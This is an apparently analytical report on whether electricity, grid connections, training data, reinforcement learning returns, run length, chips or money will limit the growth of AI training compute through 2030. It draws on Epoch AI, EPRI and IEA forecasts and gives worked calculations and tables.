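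Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, runs stay the same length and efficiency improves by 40% a year. The power needed then grows 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold a year. Starting from 150 MW for Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run would need 1.9 gigawatts (GW) in 2027, 6.8 GW in 2028 and 87 GW in 2030. EPRI expects all the AI data centres in the United States to have a little over 50 GW in 2030. On these assumptions, fivefold growth could not last until 2030, even if one company had every AI chip in the country.

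### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. They started from about 100 MW in early 2025 and sampled a growth rate for each factor at random from a range. The ranges were 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold a year for training compute, with a central rate of 4.2, 33% to 52% a year for efficiency, and 10% to 20% a year for run length. The higher efficiency rate assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. In most of the samples, power grew between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year.

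| Case | Training compute | Run length | Energy efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5× | unchanged | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| EPRI's illustration of past growth | 4× | 1.26× | 1.4× | 2.3× |
| EPRI, longer runs and efficient chips | 4.2× | 1.2× | 1.52× | 2.3× |
| EPRI, shorter runs and less efficient chips | 4.2× | 1.1× | 1.33× | 2.9× |

The forecast exceeds the past trend mainly because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly while training compute keeps growing at the same rate. Companies would then have to expand their clusters faster. EPRI acknowledges that they might instead accept slower growth in compute. The upper part of the range would then be too high. Epoch AI also warns that the forecast does not model limits on electricity supply, so 16 GW may not be feasible.

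Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading supercomputer would need 9 GW of power in June 2030, but they also extended past trends, and some of them work at Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

GPT-6 Astra's training run, the largest of 2026 whose cluster size is public, seems to be below the forecast for power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW would support about 3.7 million Grace Blackwell chips, or 2.7 kW each. At that rate, Astra's 100,000 chips would need about 270 MW, while the forecast reaches roughly 350 to 550 MW by September 2026. But OpenAI said only that it used more than 100,000 chips, so the run could have drawn much more power.

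### How large are the biggest sites?

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not cooling. Total power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
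| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Training Astra took an estimated 270 MW, about a quarter of what New Carlisle can now supply. The largest sites were smaller while OpenAI was training Astra, but the power available at a single site probably did not limit the size of that run.

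Fairwater Wisconsin should need about 2.7 GW in total when Microsoft completes it in the second quarter of 2028. That is more than the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI forecasts for that year's largest training runs. A run at the low end of the 2030 forecast would need a site with one and a half times Fairwater's power, and a run at the high end would need six times as much.

The planned sites suggest a slowdown. Going from 1,037 MW now to 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028 would be growth of about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has begun, so a fast builder could still beat Microsoft. But Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so a typical site that breaks ground now would reach a gigawatt only around the start of 2029.

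Epoch AI measures the time from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun on the land to when the whole site's capacity reaches 1 GW. The 2.1 years therefore exclude the time a company spends finding land and applying for power before that work begins.

### Is there enough electricity in total?

Data centres of all kinds use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Few countries could therefore host the whole industry, though many could host one large site.

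Forecasts of AI power for 2030 differ widely. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that the power use of AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year. EPRI expects AI power capacity to grow 60–70% a year, to more than 100 GW worldwide. A training run of 4–16 GW would use 4–16% of that capacity, compared with Astra's share of about 1% of the world's AI chips. If the IEA is right, such a run would need a much larger share.

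Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* (2026) reports that EPRI has since estimated that data centres of all kinds will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now. To meet that demand, the country would have to add supply much faster than it is used to. Electricity use there hardly grew between 2005 and 2023, and last grew by 5% or more a year between the 1950s and the 1970s.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the United States will probably be able to supply enough electricity. He argues that generation stagnated because demand did, since electricity prices stayed roughly flat after inflation. If supply had been the constraint, prices should have risen.

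A country can have enough electricity overall while some regions run short. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. ERCOT, which supplies most of Texas, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. In Virginia, data centres already use more than a quarter of the electricity, and EPRI expects their share to reach 41–59% by 2030.

### Waiting for a connection

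Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a large new user, it simulates how the connection would affect the grid at peak demand. If a power line or transformer would overload, someone has to pay for an upgrade and the utility has to build it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that this process, rather than a lack of energy, is the main bottleneck. The typical new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

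Large users have a separate queue with similar problems. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to ERCOT, whose highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Many of those projects will never be built. Developers often apply for several locations and build at one, or apply before they have any customers, and they have withdrawn 72% of all connection requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it. The queue therefore greatly exaggerates demand, but CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* still reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market.

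A company with a grid connection still needs equipment and permits. The IEA reports that transformers and gas turbines became harder to get over the past year, and that the number of proposed data centres is straining the authorities that must approve them.

Local opposition can add to the delay. A Heatmap headline in a Faster, Please! news round-up is about lawsuits challenging data centre moratoria as unconstitutional, which suggests that some places have tried to stop construction. Residents worry about their bills, though the evidence on prices is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's estimate that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to early 2026. But between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in the states with the most data centres.

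### Generating power on site

When xAI opened Colossus in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines rather than wait for a grid upgrade, and so was able to start within months. But the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

On-site power is usually less reliable than the grid and costs more. It is also hard to scale up, because a gigawatt of gas generation may need a large new pipeline. When Epoch AI studied the problem, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Developers have since proposed many more gas projects, but the IEA's satellite tracking shows that many are still at an early stage. Gas plants also have difficulty matching an AI data centre's demand, which can swing widely and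 suddenly. Developers can add batteries to smooth the swings, at extra cost.

### Using less power at peak times

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, who found that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut back at peak times. The cuts would total 0.25% of the data centres' yearly energy use, or about 22 hours at full power.

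A single site would lose little computing time. A run spread over many sites could lose more, because demand peaks at different times in different places. If 23 sites each stopped for 22 hours a year, never at the same time, and the whole run paused each time, it would lose 21 days a year. The developer could avoid most of this loss by giving a stopped site's work to the others. Ostrovsky notes that if flexible operation were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

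### Training across several sites

A company that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. The sites then exchange and combine their parameter changes, so they start the next batch with identical copies.

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10 GW training run across many sites. It found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, and imagined a data centre beside each one, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The fibre would cost about $290 million to buy and install, and the switches another $120 million. Together, that is about 0.2% of the $240 billion that the buildings and servers would cost.

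Exchanging the parameter changes would add at most five days to a 100-day run. If $150 billion worth of servers lose 28% of their value a year, those five days would cost up to $600 million, which could be more than the cost of the network. Both costs are small compared with that of the cluster. The harder problems are practical, such as getting permits in many states and keeping a run going when a site or connection fails. These particular power plants also might not be available.

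Companies already split training runs between data centres on a smaller scale. Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Google to have four campuses close to one another by 2026 that could together form a gigawatt-scale training cluster. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before spreading runs over long distances.

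Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would pass the top of that range in mid-2029. A network of American sites could supply 2 to 45 GW, so splitting a run across sites might allow several times more compute. Splitting would not reduce the total power or the number of chips that a run needs.

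### Can companies buy their way out?

The heads of several large AI companies call power a limit. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Pilz and colleagues also expected power to become the main constraint on the largest supercomputers. AI companies have an interest in stressing the shortage because they want governments to speed up approvals. Anthropic, for example, points out that China added more than 400 GW of power in a year while the United States added only several dozen, and it proposes faster environmental reviews and building data centres on federal land.

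Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that warnings about electricity supply are overstated. China has abundant electricity, yet its largest AI sites have far less computing capacity than America's, which supports this argument.

Costs are another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware. Running that gigawatt for a year, with another 20% for cooling, takes about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs $1.7 billion even at the average American household price of 16 cents. At the same 28% rate as before, the hardware loses about $8.4 billion of its value that year. A company that can afford the chips could therefore pay twice the usual price for electricity.

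Delay is much more expensive than electricity. At Dylan Patel's upper figure for Anthropic's revenue, $50 million a year per megawatt, a gigawatt site that opens one month late loses up to $4 billion in sales, more than it would spend on electricity in two years. This is why developers care more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

But a company cannot pay to move up a first-come, first-served queue for grid connections. It can pay for turbines, batteries, or a site that already has a connection, but these can also run short. Works in Progress therefore proposes that grid operators auction faster connections, which would let AI companies outbid less valuable projects. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business professor quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, similarly sees local bottlenecks rather than an absolute lack of electricity.

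CSIS makes the stronger claim that the big cloud companies cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. If that were still common in late 2026, we would expect those companies to have been buying fewer chips, but TSMC could not meet demand even after allowing for the power available to its customers.

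## Can training data and training time keep up?

Good public text could become scarce for the largest training runs by about 2028, and runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Neither limit is as hard as a shortage of chips or electricity. A company can train on old text again when it runs out of new text, and it can let a run continue for a second year. But extra compute would then improve the model less than it does now.

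### How much text does a larger run need?

The Chinchilla rule recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is 6ND, this gives

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

Five times the compute therefore needs about 2.2 times the tokens. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 41 trillion tokens if all its compute went to pretraining, and a run with 100 times the compute would need 410 trillion.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised). They used the size of Google's index to estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use only 10–40% of this text without making their models much worse, but that training on the same text several times could raise its value up to fivefold. These adjustments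 largely cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to need all the available training data in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. They assume that the supply of data grows by at most 10% a year, so it would not grow much before then. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will also reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028.

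Newer estimates differ mainly in which text they include. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most training datasets, at more than 100 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues count only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online post, gives datasets of 36 trillion tokens for the Chinese model Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Since both exceed 10 trillion tokens, they must include lower-quality text or data from other sources.

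### Why sparse models want more text

In a mixture-of-experts model, parameters that are inactive for a given token add almost no compute, but they still let the model store more knowledge. A lack of parameters therefore limits a mixture-of-experts model less than an ordinary ("dense") model trained with the same compute, and it gains more from extra text.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) measured this with more than 280 small models. For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, its fitted formula puts the optimum at 5.7 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 37 per active parameter for a model with 32 experts, 6.5 times as many. At 10²² FLOP the optima are 4.7 and 11, and the ratio falls to 2.4. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds, at each of five compute budgets, that sparser models should have fewer active parameters.

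*Slowdown After 2028* assumes that frontier models need much more data. It starts from 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta found best for Llama 3.1 405B, and multiplies by six for a model that activates one expert in 32. The table compares the resulting 240 tokens per parameter with the usual 20.

| Training compute | Date, at 5× a year from Grok 4 | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 240 per active parameter |
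|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | July 2025 | 41 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | late 2026 | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | mid-2028 | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The higher figures are probably overestimates, because the ratio in Ludziejewski and colleagues' formula shrinks as compute grows. Nobody outside the leading companies can say how large the error is, because the largest model in that study had only 2.7 billion active parameters. If the higher figures are right, text is already scarce for the largest sparse models.

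### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an older formula in which each further epoch is worth less than the one before, and the total value of the text approaches a ceiling. Under this formula, repeating the data can stop helping but can never make the model worse.

Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that repeating training text can make a model worse. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared them with models that had seen the same text once or an equal amount of new text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter,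 and after about ten for those trained on 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared did worse than a single epoch on the same text.

Models also learned less when they saw one portion of the text several times in a row than when the repeats were spread out.

The amount of text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so five epochs support about 25 times as much compute as one. That covers two years of growth at a factor of five per year. With 40 trillion unique tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, five epochs are enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend reaches in mid-2027. At 240 tokens per active parameter, they are enough for only 10²⁷ FLOP. In both cases the model would be worse than one trained entirely on new text.

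Larger models also did best with fewer repetitions of the data. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

### Can more compute make up for less text?

Chai and Xiong kept the training method fixed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, instead looked for the best method when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of text. With standard settings, models with too many parameters, or trained for too many epochs, began to memorise the text, and their error on new text rose.

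Two changes helped. The first was to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Models then kept improving as they got larger, up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. With unlimited compute, the two changes together should do as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times as much text.

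However, the gains from more compute eventually run out. With higher weight decay alone, the error falls towards 3.43 as the model grows, and on the fitted curve the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of that limit. Training it for eight epochs took about 1,100 times as much compute as training a Chinchilla-sized model. A company could therefore use four years of fivefold annual growth in compute on a fixed collection of text, but by the end it would be spending enormous sums for tiny improvements.

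Kim and colleagues project that their savings would persist with more text, but the largest known datasets are about 200,000 times the size of theirs. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers disagree about whether data will limit AI progress. Some argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, in which case a shortage might never matter.

### Images, video and private messages

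Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to about 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed text would make the raw supply about four times as large, enough to support about 18 times the compute, or less than two more years of growth. Bengio and colleagues put video at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion tokens, but point out that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. It is uncertain how much a language model would learn from video.

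Social media and messaging apps hold roughly another two quadrillion tokens. Using this data would violate people's privacy, and it belongs to rival companies, so no single developer could get all of it.

Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

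### Synthetic data

AI models can produce text far more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, errors build up and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. There is much less evidence that synthetic data works for writing or strategy, where answers are hard to check.

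Making synthetic data also uses compute. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, generation takes 20N FLOP for every token kept, more than three times as much as training on it. A shortage of human text could therefore increase the demand for compute.

### How much compute can reinforcement learning use?

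Reinforcement learning can turn a small set of problems into a large amount of training material, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Over 200 training steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, a model produced about 1.6 million attempts.

The returns eventually level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring them, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

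R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model gets 90% of the gain at 9 times M and 99% at 99 times M.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Their best method had a ceiling of 61%. Some changes in method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. Larger models had higher ceilings, so developers who want to keep increasing reinforcement learning compute may also need to keep scaling up pretraining.

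Even their longest run used less than 0.2% of Grok 4's training compute. Doubling the compute is also a modest test, since Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI and xAI each used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 and Grok 4 as for their previous models.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. After reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt, but often solved fewer when given 1,024 attempts at each. This suggests that training made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of methods they tried. On a planning task called BoxNet, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

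In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is pessimistic about the returns to reinforcement learning. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when answering. Another version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, adds a rough guess that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much pretraining. At fivefold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years, while a hundredfold increase takes 2.9. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind such estimates are limited.

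For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would only have doubled the total. Once the two are equal, further increases in reinforcement learning require far more compute. If pretraining then stopped growing and total training compute still grew fivefold a year, reinforcement learning would make up 90% of the total after one year and 98% after two. Companies would pay for that only if the returns were much better than Ord expects.

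### How long should a training run last?

Training time for language models in the top 5 has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But a company that starts a long run commits to today's methods and many of today's chips. It could use better ones by starting later.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts L years before that date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a rate of g a year, then

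useful compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL)

"Useful" means that a better algorithm counts as extra compute. Starting slightly later costs the company a fraction 1/L of its training time per year of delay, but improves its chips and methods at the rate g. The best length is where the two are equal:

L = 1 ÷ g

Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. On these assumptions, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2). Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

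The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of sixfold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold when post-training is included.

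| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Best length of a run |
|---|---|
| 2.7× | 9.3 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months |
| 6× | 5.7 months |
| 10× | 4.6 months |

The leading runs have usually lasted two to four months, which may already be close to the best length if the fastest rate applies. The slower rates are probably more relevant, because a company can still apply new post-training methods after pretraining ends.

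Nine months is also a soft limit. With Epoch AI's figures, a 12-month run gives 94% as much useful compute as an 8.6-month run, and an 18-month run gives 70%. Companies that rent their chips have more reason to keep runs short, because they can wait and then rent more chips for less time.

### What if runs stop getting longer?

If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would fall to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold a year, if runs stopped getting longer. Over five years, training compute would then rise about 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold.

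Companies could make up the difference by expanding their clusters faster. The computing power used in the largest run would then have to grow fivefold a year, while that of the largest single data centre has been growing only 3.3-fold a year. For a while, companies could close this gap by using more of a site for one run or by combining several sites.

### The speed limit on a single run

Adding chips cannot replace training time forever. The first Transformer trained on 8 GPUs in 12 hours, according to an Epoch AI article reposted on Longterm Wiki, and Llama 3.1 405B later trained on 16,000. As a cluster grows, its chips have to exchange more data every second and may spend more of their time waiting.

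The training program also has to adjust the parameters after each batch of text before starting the next. Larger batches mean fewer adjustments, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves each adjustment.

A rough calculation suggests how far away this limit is. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 410 trillion tokens. With batches of 20 million tokens, that is about 20 million steps, or 1.1 seconds per step in a run of 8.6 months. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and communication between chips delays each layer by a millisecond in each direction. Each step then takes at least 0.2 seconds, so the largest run that fits in 8.6 months is about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 3,000 times Grok 4's compute. Growth of fivefold a year would reach that in 2030. If the delay is a tenth as long, the limit is 100 times higher, and growth would reach it in 2033.

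These delays and the batch size are assumptions, and the limit is sensitive to both. Doubling the batch size would raise the limit fourfold. A sparse model that needed 240 tokens per active parameter would have a limit 12 times lower. Compute growing fivefold a year would reach that lower limit about a year and a half sooner.

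## Which limit would bind first?

In late 2026, a shortage of chips limits training compute more than electricity, data or money does. Money will probably become the main limit around 2030, when the leading AI companies can no longer grow quickly by taking over chips that others were using.

### How to tell that a limit binds

A limit binds if relaxing it, with everything else unchanged, would raise training compute. Economists measure this with a shadow price. If C is the largest training run a company can do with its present chips, power, data and money, then

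shadow price of an input = increase in C ÷ increase in the input

An input that the company has to spare has a shadow price of zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip needs 2.5 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, so 1 MW can run 400 chips.

| | Chips | Power | Chips running | Effect of 1 MW more | Effect of 400 chips more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, January | 100,000 | 200 MW | 80,000 | +0.5% | none |
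| Company A, March | 100,000 | 300 MW | 100,000 | none | +0.4% |
| Company B, January | 60,000 | 200 MW | 60,000 | none | +0.7% |

In January, company A has 20,000 chips sitting idle because it lacks the power to run them. By March its utility has supplied another 100 MW, and A now needs more chips, although it has as many as before. Company B needs chips from the start, and in January it has enough spare power to run A's idle ones, so the two could make a deal then.

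If a company can buy as much of everything as it wants at the market price, only its budget binds. But a shortage raises prices, so the same budget buys less. When memory is scarce, for example, the company can appear to be limited only by its budget.

The slowest-growing input does not necessarily bind first, because the limit also depends on how much of each input is already available. A Stanford University course page names energy as the current bottleneck because energy capacity is growing by 15% a year and chip production by 45%. But if a company had 1,000 MW of power and its chips needed less, chips would be the limit until they needed all of it, even if the power supply stopped growing.

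### What the signs show in 2026

Shadow prices are not directly observable, so analysts look for rising prices, queues, rationing and idle inputs.

Renting a chip for an hour costs about 30% more than it did at the start of the year. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that higher prices for components, including memory, added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

Amazon's cloud business has sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Some customers have trouble getting even ordinary servers. This shows that something is scarce, but not whether it is chips, buildings or power.

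Rationing is harder to interpret. Stanciuc's *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (2026) reports that Microsoft has given its Copilot assistant priority over cloud customers for chips. Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* points out that heavy users of a flat-rate subscription can cost more to serve than they pay. A company might limit them even if it had plenty of chips.

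An idle input is the most useful sign, because an input that sits unused is not the one limiting growth. Microsoft, for example, had money that it could not yet turn into computing. It spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft also cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

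### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated how much power, chip production and data would be available by then, and what share one company could use for a single run. It then calculated the most training compute each supply would allow, assuming runs of two to nine months. Communication delays between chips set a fourth limit.

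| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The ranges come from a simulation that drew each uncertain number at random, with some of the numbers correlated. For example, draws with fast growth in chip production tended to have fast growth in power supply, since a boom would raise investment in both.

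Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, the size that fourfold annual growth would reach from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. It expected power to be the first limit to bind and chips the second. It assessed whether a company willing to pay for such a run could carry it out, not whether any company would pay.

For power, for example, Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030. It guessed that the best-supplied company would control 33% of this and could use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives about 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW.

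### How the forecast has held up

The growth rate still looks about right. Fourfold annual growth from 2024 gives roughly 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A rough estimate for Astra is 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it depends on a guess about how long the training run lasted.

The computing power of the chips produced has grown about 2.5-fold a year, in the upper half of the range Epoch AI forecast. Epoch AI expected the number of chips made to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44%, which together give 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth. It also correctly identified packaging and memory as the scarce components. It did not expect a shortage of logic wafers, but by late 2026 TSMC could not make enough of those either.

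The power forecast for 2030 was too low. Epoch AI now expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, so they could reach the forecast level more than two years early.

The 33% share assumed for one company has been too high so far, since OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If a company had 11% of the 50 GW that EPRI expects in the United States in 2030 and gave 80% of that share to one run, the run would get 4.4 GW, somewhat below the 6 GW needed. The two errors therefore partly cancel out. OpenAI's share has been rising, but no company is known to have given close to 80% of its computing to one run.

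Epoch AI also underestimated how quickly spending would grow. As a sign of ambition, it cited reports of a data centre that might cost $100 billion and open in 2028. Amazon alone now expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that growth could continue to 2030, this time taking investment into account. It projected that the cluster for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, and listed a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

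### How much of their income are companies spending?

Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, investment in AI data centres and their equipment was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share (Epoch AI).

Most of the money comes from a few cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that part of the increase reflects higher equipment prices, so computing capacity will grow less than spending.

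Until recently, these companies could pay for everything from their own income. The bank Jefferies estimates that capital spending will take 92% of the largest American cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023 (*AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests, and free cash flow is what remains after capital spending.

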